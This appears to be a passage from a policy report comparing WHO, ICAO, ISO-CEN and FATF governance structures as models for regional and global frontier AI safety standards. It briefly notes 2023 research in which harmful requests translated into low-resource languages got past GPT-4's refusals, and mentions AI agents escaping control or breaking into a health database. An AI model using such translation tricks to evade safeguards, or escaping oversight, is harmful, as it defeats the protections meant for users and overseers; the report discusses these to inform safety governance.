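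The Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed the problem. Laboratories confirmed the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, but the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. More than 11,000 people died. That October the Associated Press obtained an internal WHO draft containing a complaint that the heads of the country offices in Africa were political appointees, chosen by a regional director who did not answer to headquarters in Geneva.

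The official reviews spread the blame more widely. A panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reported in July 2015 that the declaration had come unjustifiably late and that the WHO lacked the capacity and culture to handle emergencies. It wanted country representatives to speak independently, and the regional director and director-general to back them when a government objected. A UN panel under Jakaya Kikwete, a former president of Tanzania, called in early 2016 for a clear line of command through the whole organisation in a health crisis.

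Defenders of regional autonomy can reasonably reply that WHO headquarters in Geneva was slow too. Emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed senior officials there discussing an emergency declaration in early June and holding back, partly for fear of antagonising the affected countries. The Pan American Health Organization, which serves as the WHO's office for the Americas, is the most independent of the six regional offices and has one of the best records. It is older than the WHO and has its own constitution and budget, and its region was the first to be certified polio-free, in 1994. Elected directors also have access to ministers that a headquarters official might not get.

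On this evidence, regional autonomy did harm in one region during a fast emergency and seems to have done good in another over decades of vaccination. The member states' response in 2016 is consistent with this. They kept the elections but created a separate emergencies programme with one budget, one workforce and one line of authority across all three levels of the organisation. An AI arrangement could copy this division. Regions could set their own pace for training officials and advising ministries, under people they have chosen. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control should go straight to the centre and every other region, without needing a regional director's approval.

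### Declared differences in aviation

Aviation combines common rules with national variation in another way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts standards on matters from pilots' licences to runway lighting under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Article 38 allows a state to depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary, but the state must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. ICAO's council then informs all the other states.

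This allows ICAO to set demanding standards without losing the states that cannot meet them yet. It also keeps the differences visible, which matters because the danger comes mainly from differences that others have not heard about. American air traffic controllers, for example, give air pressure in inches of mercury, while most of the world uses hectopascals. A crew that doesn't know this could set its altimeter incorrectly and fly at the wrong height.

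The convention also limits what states can vary. Article 12 applies ICAO's rules over the high seas, where no state has sovereignty, and states cannot file differences from them there. Two aircraft from different countries that meet over the Atlantic have to follow the same rule about which one gives way. ICAO publishes supplementary procedures to allow variation within a region, but its council must approve them, so a region cannot change the rules by itself.

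The system's main weakness is that it depends on states to report on themselves. Many have filed late or not at all, and an empty entry may mean that a state complies fully or that its aviation ministry was too busy to report. There is also no test of whether a state's reasons for a difference are good enough. Under an AI version of Article 38, a government could exempt a favoured developer from safety tests by calling them impracticable. A notification system therefore works best where disclosing a difference removes most of the danger, as it does with units of air pressure. Disclosure would do little to protect anyone if a neighbouring country did not test its models for biological risks.

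### Global standards with European annexes

Industrial standards are a more elaborate model. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write voluntary standards for the world, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them for Europe. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links CEN with ISO. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced earlier agreements signed in Lugano and Dresden, links CENELEC with the IEC.

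According to CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), once ISO and CEN have both opened a project on the same subject, one of them leads the drafting. ISO leads by default. CEN can lead only if it justifies the request and a simple majority of the participating ISO members from outside CEN agrees. Both organisations then vote on the draft in parallel, and if both approve it, they publish the same text.

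When a standard supports a piece of EU legislation, the European edition has an extra part, Annex Z, which links the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. ISO leaves this annex out of the international edition. Before the final vote, a consultant checks whether the draft meets the law. A negative finding suspends the vote for up to 12 weeks while the two committees look for a solution. They can revise the draft, drop the legal link, abandon the project, or take it out of the agreement so that Europe can proceed alone.

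CEN may also adopt a finished ISO standard with changes, but it then has to explain them and give the document a different reference number. Only 0.17 per cent of CEN's standards are modified versions of ISO's, while about 35 per cent are identical to ISO's and 65 per cent are purely European. European committees seem to bargain during the drafting and write their own standard when that fails. European standards follow international ones more closely in electrical engineering, where CEN-CENELEC says 80 per cent are identical to IEC publications or based on them.

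CEN draws less on ISO for standards that support EU legislation. Of the standards it has offered for this purpose, 28.5 per cent are identical to ISO's or based on them, and the rest have no connection with ISO. Other regions get much less from ISO than Europe does. According to *FAQs on the Vienna Agreement*, an older guide to the arrangement, ISO's agreements with the Arab and Pan-American standards organisations generally cover only the exchange of information. Parallel drafting requires committees, translators and technical staff on both sides, and most of the regional AI bodies lack them.

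### Why Europe's AI standards are late

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for harmonised standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

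The committee missed its first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, which they set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry would skip the final vote. The two organisations aimed to have the standards by the end of 2026.

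Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced it had cited the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management for companies that provide high-risk systems. The other standards were still in development that month. The EU gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing its high-risk rules.

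JTC 21 had international standards to draw on. By July 2026 the AI committee of ISO and the IEC had published 44, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and JTC 21 had adopted some of them, including one on terminology. But JTC 21 declined to work with ISO and the IEC on two key standards (risk management and trustworthiness) because of what ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) calls the specificities of the European context.

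*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that the international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A bank could follow the standards' approach by managing the risk that a faulty credit model loses it money. The Act's approach would make the bank consider the person whom the model wrongly refuses a loan. An annex cannot resolve this difference, because the standards and the Act define risk differently.

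The rest of the delay has more ordinary causes. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended the committee's meeting in May 2025, and national committees supplied over 1,000 more, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). Adam Leon Smith, who edits several of the standards, says the Commission asked for standards in areas that have no established state of the art. He also points out that such delays are common in Europe, where revising one cement standard has taken more than a decade. A global committee would also have lacked established methods, so regional adaptation explains only part of the delay.

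The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus. Smith's later post, *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated disputes over working methods and the rules of participation.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the EU's AI standards, and asked for the experts' affiliations. The European Commission replied that it must monitor the drafting closely and can refuse to endorse the result, but has no power to interfere in the technical content. Its officials had earlier told the group that they held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around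 development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

None of this work covers frontier models specifically. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption that harmonised standards do. But Europe has more money, staff and experience in writing standards than any other region, and its first harmonised standard still came more than five years after the committee was founded. If each region had to rewrite a global AI safety standard before using it, the standard would be out of date almost everywhere. Its drafters could avoid some of this rewriting by agreeing at the start whom the standard protects, since that was the point on which Europe and ISO disagreed.

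### Should regions adapt AI safety standards?

After the G7 published principles for advanced AI in October 2023, Var Shankar argued in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* that regional organisations should turn global standards into regional guidance. Money-laundering risks vary by region, he wrote, and the risks of advanced AI in Southeast Asia may likewise differ from those in the United States or the Middle East.

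Shankar's analogy holds if "guidance" means advice about how to apply a standard. The FATF's regional bodies study how criminals launder money in their part of the world, and countries are supposed to put more effort where their own risks are higher. But Papua New Guinea and France face the same 40 recommendations. The FATF's experience therefore supports regional advice under a single standard, not regional standards. Shankar also warns that parts of the FATF's system would not transfer easily to AI, and that critics have found the system slow and too demanding.

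Some AI risks differ by region. Language is the clearest example. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got past GPT-4's refusals far more often than in English. Newer models may do better, but a developer in California is unlikely to check every language spoken in West Africa unless someone in the region asks and helps write the tests. Misuse also differs. A regional body in Southeast Asia might worry most about the scam compounds that operate there, and one in East Africa about fraud against mobile money users.

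Capability thresholds are different, because a model has the same parameters wherever it runs. If it can help a novice make a biological weapon, it can do so in Nairobi and in Oslo, and the disease would not stay in one region. Developers would also have a reason to release a model first in a region with weaker rules, and users elsewhere might need only an internet connection to reach it. Once someone has published the model's parameters, a stricter rule in another region has very little effect.

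A better objection to uniform thresholds is that the damage a model can do depends on local defences. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous to a country whose hospitals run old software. That country has a strong reason to add protections, such as help with updating the hospitals' systems or limits on who may use the model's hacking skills. The extra danger would also justify a stricter threshold for using the model there. Good defences do not justify a laxer threshold, however, because users in a well-defended country can attack targets abroad.

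Global thresholds can therefore set a minimum level of caution. A region that acts at a lower level of capability than the global standard requires may lose some useful products, but it does not endanger anyone else. Incident severity levels, however, must be the same in every region. If Europe rated an escape by an AI agent as level 5 and ASEAN rated the same kind of event as level 3, the reports would not show whether such escapes were becoming more common, and an alarm set to go off at level 4 would not go off in ASEAN. Even a stricter regional scale would do harm, because it would fill the shared record with false alarms.

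The nuclear industry has used a single seven-level severity scale since 1990, though countries can still apply the levels differently. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 and raised the rating to level 7 only a month later. But France's nuclear regulator could say within days that the rating was too low, and be understood, because both countries were using the same scale.

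Applied to the parts of a frontier AI standard, this reasoning gives roughly the following division.

| Part of the standard | The same everywhere | Open to regions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Core tasks, and how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities | Extra tests in local languages |
| Risk thresholds | The level at which a developer must act at the latest | Stricter levels for use in the region |
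| Safeguards | Minimum protection against theft of a model's parameters | Extra measures against local kinds of misuse |
| Incident reporting | Severity levels, and the longest time allowed for a report | Which office receives reports, and in what languages |
| Advice on using AI | Nothing | Guidance for hospitals, schools, farms and power grids |

The hardest item to assign to the global or regional level is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities. A tester who gives a model few tools and little time will find fewer dangerous abilities. If regional laboratories decided this seemingly technical detail for themselves, a region could keep the global threshold word for word and still let almost any model pass. The standard-setter would have to control the testing method as well as the threshold, much as the FATF keeps control of how its standards are interpreted.

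### Signs of dilution

Regional versions can weaken a standard without anyone announcing it. One early sign is a change from "must" to "should". The JRC notes that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption that a company meets the law. An assessor would also struggle to use such a document to establish compliance. Another early sign is a regional text that keeps the global standard's name but changes its content, which the Vienna Agreement's rule on reference numbers is meant to prevent.

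Real regional needs should produce some rules stricter than the global standard and some looser. If nearly all of a region's changes make things easier for developers, and the region hosts developers or hopes to attract them, commercial interest is the likelier explanation. An empty register of differences should also raise suspicion if the region's laws plainly do not match the standard.

One warning sign is that a regional body begins to settle questions of interpretation itself instead of sending them to the standard-setter. Another is that it cannot tell the public who drafted its rules and who employs those drafters. The most direct test would be to give the same model to laboratories in two regions. If testers with the same access and time find that the model crosses a threshold in one region but stays well below it in the other, at least one region is no longer applying the common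 standard.

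## Deciding who belongs to which body

Almost every country has promised to apply the FATF's standard, although few of them belong to the FATF. Its network covers 205 jurisdictions, which are either countries or territories with their own financial laws, such as Hong Kong. The FATF lists 38 of these as members, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies, are also members, bringing the total to 40.

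Of the 205 jurisdictions that have accepted the standard, 38 have their own seat at the FATF and 167, about four in five, do not. Thirteen of the 167 are EU countries, including Poland, that have an indirect voice through the Commission, and five are Gulf states, including Kuwait, that have one through the Gulf council. The other 149, apart from a few guests, have a voice in the FATF only through a regional body.

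A seat matters most when the FATF decides which countries to put on its grey list. Uganda's financial intelligence unit, the FIA (2025), explains that the 40 members make every decision to list or delist a country by consensus. Members can be listed too, as South Africa was from February 2023 to October 2025. The FATF also listed Kuwait, which has an indirect seat, on the same day as Papua New Guinea. But only members, not the 149, take part in decisions about other countries.

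The FATF has stayed small on purpose. It admits countries that matter to the international financial system and expects them to do reasonably well in an evaluation first. Indonesia, the newest member, joined in October 2023. The FATF's 40 members can still agree on a difficult text, which would probably be impossible with 205.

### Belonging to both levels

Many FATF members also belong to a regional body, and some belong to two. Asia-Plus' *The 42nd plenary week of EGA ongoing in Moscow* (2025) lists the Eurasian Group's nine members as Belarus, China, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. China, India and Russia are also in the FATF. China and India belong to the Asia/Pacific Group too, so each is in three bodies that apply the same 40 recommendations.

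The FATF has several rules for managing this membership overlap. The regional bodies are associate members of the FATF, and each side opens its documents and meetings to the other. Under the APG's terms of reference, the FATF's president and secretariat attend APG meetings on the same basis as the APG's co-chairs and secretariat attend the FATF's.

People who attend FATF meetings for a regional body are supposed to speak for that body, not their own country. A Fijian official in the Asia/Pacific Group's delegation should present the group's view of a draft recommendation, even if Fiji would prefer something else. Otherwise Japan, which belongs to both bodies, could argue its case once from its own seat and again from the group's. The rule works only if the regional body has agreed on a view beforehand.

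The two levels also avoid evaluating the same country twice. In June 2026 the FATF's members adopted a joint evaluation of Canada by the FATF and the Asia/Pacific Group (FATF, 2026), four months after adopting a joint evaluation of Singapore. For China, the FATF decided in February 2025 that the IMF would lead the evaluation. The EAG, a regional body, agreed in May and rearranged its schedule to fit the FATF's decision, although there may be no formal hierarchy between the two levels.

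Overlapping membership also affects what happens after a country leaves the grey list. Mozambique and South Africa came off it in October 2025. The FATF (2025) left further work with Mozambique to the regional body for eastern and southern Africa. South Africa belongs to both bodies and continues to work with the FATF, in coordination with the regional body.

### What overlap carries between levels

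The main benefit of dual membership is that officials who helped write a rule can explain it to neighbouring countries. When the Eurasian Group met in Turkmenistan in May 2026, its members discussed how to adopt the FATF's new provisions on extended confiscation, which let courts seize assets that a convicted criminal cannot account for. They also held a workshop on the revised recommendation about charities, according to the EAG (2026). India attended, having helped to adopt both changes as an FATF member. An Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, became the FATF's vice-president that July.

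The FATF and the regional bodies are in frequent contact. According to NGM's *About the FATF*, 177 FATF projects involved the regional bodies' secretariats or members in 2024–25. In the same period, 146 jurisdictions took part in person in the FATF's three plenary meetings. Well over a hundred of these were not FATF members, and about 59 other jurisdictions sent nobody.

A country that belongs to two or three bodies pays several subscriptions, sends staff to more meetings and answers more questionnaires. India and China can afford this, but poorer countries struggle with even one membership. Couvée reports in *Despite Suspension, Russia Still Wields Power Inside FATF* that late payment of fees was on the agenda when the eastern and southern African group met in April 2024.

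A state with several memberships can also choose to work through whichever body treats it most favourably. A large state that belongs to both the FATF and a regional body usually knows more than its neighbours about what the FATF wants, and has more experts to offer them. Khamzaev, in *Regionalisation of International Initiatives*, a study of the Eurasian Group, argues that the FATF's flexible governance can let dominant economies influence the territories around them.

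### Russia's suspension

Russia is the best test of what overlapping membership does when a powerful member falls out with the standard-setter. In June 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the FATF barred Russia from leadership roles and from decisions on standards, governance and membership. In October it also barred Russia from its project teams and from attending regional meetings as an FATF member. Vixio's *FATF Suspends Russia Membership, Adds Nigeria, South Africa To Greylist* describes both steps. On 24 February 2023 the FATF suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended any country.

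The FATF suspended Russia for its conduct, calling the war in Ukraine a gross violation of the commitment to cooperation and mutual respect on which members had agreed to apply the standards (FATF, 2023). It did not criticize Russia's anti-money-laundering laws, and Russia had done well in its 2019 evaluation. While suspended, Russia must still apply the standards and pay its contributions, and it keeps all its rights in the Eurasian Group.

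A good argument for this arrangement is that a country outside the whole network would no longer have a duty to be evaluated, and foreign banks would lose a source of information about it. Russia also still has reasons to want a good result. On 24 November 2026 Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of its central bank, told a parliamentary committee that the bank was preparing seriously for an evaluation in 2028 because Russia's trade with friendly countries depended on it (ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026)).

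Normally the FATF itself would have followed up the 2019 evaluation of Russia. Because of Russia's suspension, the job went to the Eurasian Group. The trouble is that the group's chairman, Yury Chikhanchin, runs Russia's own financial intelligence agency. Britain and the EU imposed sanctions on him in 2023. The group re-elected him in November 2025 for another two years, as the People's Bank of China reported.

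Officials from China, India, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan wrote the follow-up report, which the group published in February 2024. They raised three of Russia's ratings from "partially compliant" to "largely compliant" and lowered one, according to the FATF's *Russian Federation's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*. One of the raised ratings covers sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A year earlier, the FATF had said it was deeply concerned by reports of arms trade between Russia and countries under UN sanctions.

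Both could be accurate, because follow-up reports assess only whether a country has the right laws, and Russia may have improved laws that it did not obey. The lowered rating, on new technologies, is weak evidence that the assessors were strict, since the FATF had tightened that recommendation and many other countries were marked down on it too. Tristram Hicks, a former British law enforcement official, told Couvée that Russia was not quite marking its own homework but was "certainly appointing the person who does the marking". According to one of Couvée's anonymous sources, the FATF declined to adopt the findings, although the report is on its website.

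Russia has also sought influence in other regions. In 2024 it asked to become an observer in the eastern and southern African group, where five of the 20 members were then on the grey list and might have welcomed its support. A European source told Couvée that Russia, already an observer in the Middle Eastern and North African body, had kept him and three other Europeans from speaking at a summit there. This is only one person's account, but Russia had lost its seat in the central body and would be likely to use the ones it still had.

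The FATF's newest attempt to include the regional bodies may let Russia back into its discussions. In June 2026 it launched a Global Strategy Group, in which its president discusses strategy with the chairs of the regional bodies. Chikhanchin is one of those chairs, and he heads an agency of Russia, whose FATF membership is suspended. Unless the FATF has excluded him, he now advises it, though only in a consultative group.

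By Polyakova's count, Ukraine has tried 14 times to get Russia onto one of the FATF's lists. She called the requests politicised and said there were no formal grounds for them. A source told Couvée that an FATF review panel came very close to recommending Russia for the grey list in February 2024. The FATF has not listed Russia, and it left the country's status unchanged again in October 2026.

Overlapping membership kept Russia under some scrutiny but made that scrutiny less credible. The FATF could hardly have removed Russia from the Eurasian Group, which rests on a separate agreement between its members, but it could have assigned the follow-up to another regional body or a team from several. An AI standard-setter would do well to adopt a rule allowing such reassignment before any dispute arises, because once a large member is involved in one, every change to the procedure looks like a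 move against that member.

### Rules that most states did not write

The oldest complaint about the FATF is that a few countries wrote rules that most of the world has to follow, and the figure of 167 makes it hard to dismiss.

One of the FATF's answers is a guest initiative that brings a few non-members to its plenary and working group meetings. The Cayman Islands and Senegal came as guests in 2024, according to The Paypers' *FATF concludes plenary marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring*. Kenya followed, and Jamaica and Nigeria joined Kenya in October 2025. The FATF describes Jamaica and Nigeria as taking part under their own flags. A guest can therefore state its own government's views, which an official speaking for a regional body is not supposed to do.

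Guests are not members, however, and members can reach consensus on a new rule or a listing without their agreement. There have also been only five guests in about two years, out of 167. The initiative probably informs members about conditions elsewhere more than it shares power.

In February 2026 the FATF agreed on measures to increase the regional bodies' "voice and participation" in its work, but the announcement gave no details. The Global Strategy Group followed four months later. It can advise on risks that cross regions but cannot adopt a standard. These changes give regions more chances to speak, but the same 40 members still make the decisions.

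The FATF can reply that its members had the expertise to write the rules and that a larger group would have written them slowly or not at all. That is a decent argument for 1989, when the FATF started with 16 members. It weakens as other countries gain experience, and it is less persuasive for AI, where there is no established standard and the founders would lose little by letting other countries help draft one.

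### Consultation without assessment

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, takes a gentler approach to non-members. In 2011 it set up six regional consultative groups, which bring its members together with about 70 other jurisdictions. The groups discuss weaknesses in the financial system and the board's plans for new rules, but they do not evaluate anyone. A member and a non-member normally co-chair each group.

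This makes it easier for a central banker to be frank. An official who admits at an Asia/Pacific Group meeting that her country cannot trace the owners of shell companies gives the country's next assessors material to use. In a consultative group, the same admission might just get her advice. Consultative groups also need far fewer staff than a programme of evaluations.

The drawback is that these groups don't show which non-members have kept their commitments. Consultation also cannot replace action by national authorities. The Financial Stability Board's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) says that meaningful progress towards the G20's goals for cross-border payments will depend on effective implementation by individual jurisdictions. A consultative group can encourage implementation, but it doesn't publish ratings that would show when a country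 has done nothing.

For frontier AI, groups like these would suit the drafting stage, when there is nothing yet to assess and the drafters need to hear from countries with no testing institute. They would also be quick to set up. But if they remained the only link to the regions once the standard was in force, most countries' compliance would go unverified.

### Who belongs to the AI forums

The AI forums' memberships overlap too, though nobody planned how. The table shows the memberships of twelve states. All twelve can attend the UN's Global Dialogue, so it has no column. A dash means that a state has not joined or that nobody has publicly named it as a member. The last column covers only the EU, ASEAN, the African Union, the Nordic-Baltic Eight and APEC.

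| State | International Network | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | World AI Cooperation Organization | G20 | Regional organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Founder | – | – | – | Member | APEC |
| China | – | – | – | Founder | Member | APEC |
| Britain | Founder | – | Signed | – | Member | – |
| France | Founder | – | Signed | – | Member | EU |
| Japan | Founder | – | Signed | – | Member | APEC |
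| Canada | Founder | Signed | Signed | – | Member | APEC |
| Netherlands | Through the EU | Signed | Signed | – | Through the EU | EU |
| Finland | Through the EU | Signed | Signed | – | Through the EU | EU, Nordic-Baltic Eight |
| Kazakhstan | – | Signed | – | Founder | – | – |
| Indonesia | – | – | – | Founder | Member | ASEAN, APEC |
| Singapore | Founder | Signed | – | – | – | ASEAN, APEC |
| Kenya | Founder | Signed | – | – | Through the African Union | African Union |

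On AI, the United States and China meet only in the G20 and APEC. Both belong to the FATF and the Asia/Pacific Group, which deal with money laundering, so regional bodies in that field never had to choose between a standard accepted by Washington and one accepted by Beijing. An AI arrangement built on the International Network would exclude China, and one built on the Shanghai organisation would exclude the United States.

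A few states could carry information between the camps. Kazakhstan has ties to both, but it is not in the International Network, so it has no direct part in the Network's work on testing methods. Singapore and Kenya, as founders of the Network, are better placed to pass methods on. Kenya is also regularly invited to other bodies' discussions. Tanner and colleagues note that France included it in the G7's discussions in June 2026, along with Brazil, Egypt, India and South Korea.

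The FATF's rule about speaking for one's region would be hard to apply in the Network. If Singapore represented ASEAN, it would have to present ASEAN's view on, say, mandatory testing before release. ASEAN has no shared view on this, and its members have signed competing texts, so Singapore would either say very little or give its own view.

Membership by jurisdiction may be more useful to copy. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but cannot join UN bodies because China objects. Yet both have been members of the Asia/Pacific Group for many years, with Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei, and APEC uses the same arrangement. An AI body that admitted jurisdictions could include Taiwan without settling its political status. The American-led Pax Silica group worked around the problem differently, with Taiwan endorsing its principles in a separate joint statement.

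### How many members an AI standard needs

A body that fights money laundering needs nearly universal membership because criminals can move money through almost any country with a bank. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes a very large number of specialised chips, and few countries have that many. The UN panel puts 75 per cent of computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

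For controlling development, which countries join an agreement therefore matters much more than how many join. An agreement between those two countries on how developers must test and protect models during training would cover about nine-tenths of this computing power, and all other countries together would add only the remaining tenth.

The percentages are a rough guide, since they cover only the largest machines, and a company can rent computers in another country. In a few years, better methods may also make it possible to train a dangerous model on a smaller cluster. A sensible core group would therefore include the other countries that host large clusters or supply essential equipment, such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. The group might then have one or two dozen members, still fewer than the FATF has.

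Once a company sells access to a model worldwide, a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta has to decide whether a hospital may rely on it, and the US and Chinese governments cannot make that decision for them. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their July meeting wanted better evidence for such deployment decisions, specifically more data on how models behave in real use. Much of that data will come from countries that have never trained a frontier model.

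Incident reporting needs wide membership because incidents can occur wherever people use AI or an agent happens to get in, and a new kind of failure can go unnoticed in any country that isn't a member. If the agent that got into Australia's health database had instead gotten into a database in a country outside the reporting system, the developer and other governments might have heard about it late or never.

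The strongest reason to include every country eventually is that a company could avoid safeguards by running its model from a country that had none. Criminals already exploit gaps between countries' rules in a similar way, and in February 2026 the FATF approved a report on how they do so and on offshore cryptocurrency firms. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so many more countries could host such a service. One willing host may be enough for a company to avoid the safeguards, which is why the FATF pursued small offshore centres that no one would have invited to write its standard.

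The two kinds of membership could work together if the founders planned for the overlap early. Singapore, for instance, might owe reports on the same incident to the International Network, ASEAN and a future global body. If each had its own form and deadline, a small institute would spend the first days of an emergency on paperwork. The FATF conducts one joint evaluation for a dual member. Similarly, the institute could file one report with whichever body it prefers, and that body would have to pass it on to the others at once.

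## Checking compliance by peer review and joint inspection

A government that receives a test result or an incident report from another region needs a reason to believe it. The FATF's network relies on peer review through mutual evaluations. Nuclear safeguards use joint inspection, in which regional and global inspectors examine the same material and draw their own conclusions. AI safety institutes have started to test models together, which is closer to joint inspection than to peer review.

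### A mutual evaluation from start to finish

Every body in the network has to follow the core steps in the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023), which the FATF last amended in June 2026. The regional bodies set the remaining details. The Inter-Governmental Action Group against Money Laundering in West Africa (GIABA, 2026) has published a timetable that shows how an evaluation of a member such as Ghana would run.

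Ghana would learn the dates of its next evaluation at least a year ahead, and they would ideally fall between five and 11 years after its last one. GIABA's director general would pick five or six assessors, mostly officials from other West African countries, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. All must have passed a training course and must disclose any conflict of interest.

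About seven months before the visit, Ghana submits its laws and explains how they meet the FATF's 40 recommendations. Ghana bears the burden of proof. For each recommendation, the assessors rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. To save time, they re-examine a recommendation only if Ghana's rules or the FATF's text has changed since the last review, or if they find a reason to doubt the old rating.

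Three months later, Ghana sends evidence on 11 "immediate outcomes", the results that the laws are supposed to produce. One is that the authorities investigate and convict money launderers. The assessors rate each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low. GIABA also asks governments throughout the network how well Ghana has cooperated with them. Ghana can respond to their comments but cannot choose who sends them, so the assessors get some evidence that Ghana does not control.

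The assessors then spend 13 to 16 working days in the country, nine or ten of them in meetings. They can ask to see bankers and other private businesses without a government official in the room. A law counts towards the ratings only if it is in force by the end of the visit, so a government gets no credit for a bill it may never pass.

At least 28 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary, the meeting of GIABA's members that adopts the report. The assessors write two drafts, and Ghana comments on both. Three outside reviewers, one of them always from the FATF's secretariat, also read the second draft. They cannot change the text, but the assessors have to answer their substantive comments. Ghana and the assessors then meet for two or three days to resolve what disagreements they can. At least six weeks before the plenary, GIABA sends the draft to the FATF's whole network for comment.

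The plenary spends three or four hours on the report, usually on three to five disputed points. The assessors' proposed ratings stand unless the members agree by consensus to change them. The FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes the same rule for the FATF's own plenary, where the assessed country has no say in the decision. Under this rule, Ghana could not get a bad rating raised with the help of only one or two friendly governments, but a single friendly government could stop the plenary from lowering a rating that was too generous.

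The report comes with a roadmap of "key recommended actions", normally no more than two or three for each outcome. Ghana has three years to carry them out. A country with good ratings then reports on its own progress, while experts from other countries check the progress of a country with poor ratings. According to the FATF, a complete evaluation takes up to 18 months, not counting those three years.

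### Who checks the assessors

After GIABA's plenary adopts the report, the FATF's secretariat circulates it to the whole network for two weeks before GIABA can publish it. If at least two governments or organisations, not counting the assessed country, raise the same serious concern, the chairs of the FATF's evaluation group decide whether to take it up. The problem must be grave enough to damage the FATF brand. For example, the assessors may have given credit for a law that was not in force, or a rating may plainly not fit the analysis behind it. If the chairs take up the concern, the group considers the case, and the FATF's plenary can tell GIABA what to correct.

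A poor report stays unpublished until GIABA and the FATF have resolved the problem. If GIABA refused to correct it, the FATF's plenary would consider further action. The threat of delay matters to a country with good ratings, because banks cannot rely on a report they have not seen, but it matters much less to a country with bad ratings, which might welcome it. It therefore makes sense to ignore complaints from the assessed country, which could otherwise use the quality review to keep its own report from being published.

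Assessors who do poor work face few consequences. If an assessor misses a deadline or writes a bad chapter, a letter goes to the head of their national delegation, and then another to the chair of GIABA's technical commission. GIABA depends on governments to lend it experts, so it can't risk being much harsher.

The review is also demanding for the other governments, which have two weeks to find any serious error in a report that can have 100 pages, plus a technical annex of up to 60 more. A small finance ministry is unlikely to do so for a country it rarely deals with. GIABA calls the problems this review is meant to catch "highly exceptional". They may be, but governments would also raise few concerns if hardly any of them read the reports closely.

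### What the ratings show

The best public figures on results come from an FATF report (2022) that drew on evaluations of 120 jurisdictions. It found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put the 40 recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But about 97 per cent of the 120 had low or moderate effectiveness ratings for preventing money laundering in banks and other private businesses, and only 10 per cent supervised those businesses effectively.

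Fifty-two per cent of the countries had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were substantially effective at it. The FATF concluded that many governments took a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without attending to results.

Part of this gap comes from how the FATF compiled the ratings. It updated the ratings for laws when countries improved them after their evaluations, but took the ratings for effectiveness from the original reports, some of which were years old. A country that passed a good law in 2018 and began enforcing it in 2019 could therefore get credit for the law but not for enforcing it. The difference between 52 and 9 per cent is probably too large for this to explain fully, and Papua New Guinea's experience also suggests that some of the gap is real.

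According to the report, more than 80 per cent of the FATF's members had substantial or high ratings for understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19 per cent of countries that belong only to regional bodies.

The published gap in ratings does not establish that regional assessors are stricter than the FATF's, or that they are fair. The FATF admits countries that are likely to do well, so its members should have better ratings whoever assesses them. If regional assessors are lenient with their neighbours, the true gap is wider than the published one. A proper test would have a regional team and an FATF team rate the same country separately, but nobody appears to have published one. Joint evaluations of countries that belong to both the FATF and a regional body don't help, because a single team writes a single report.

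### Audits by the global body

In aviation, the global body checks compliance itself. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, has run a compulsory programme of safety audits since 1999. Its auditors examine a government's aviation authority and leave that authority to oversee the airlines. They use a standard list of several hundred questions to check whether the country has an aviation law, enough qualified inspectors and a sound way of licensing pilots and airlines, and whether it routinely fixes the problems its inspectors find. ICAO publishes the percentage of questions on which the country's result was satisfactory.

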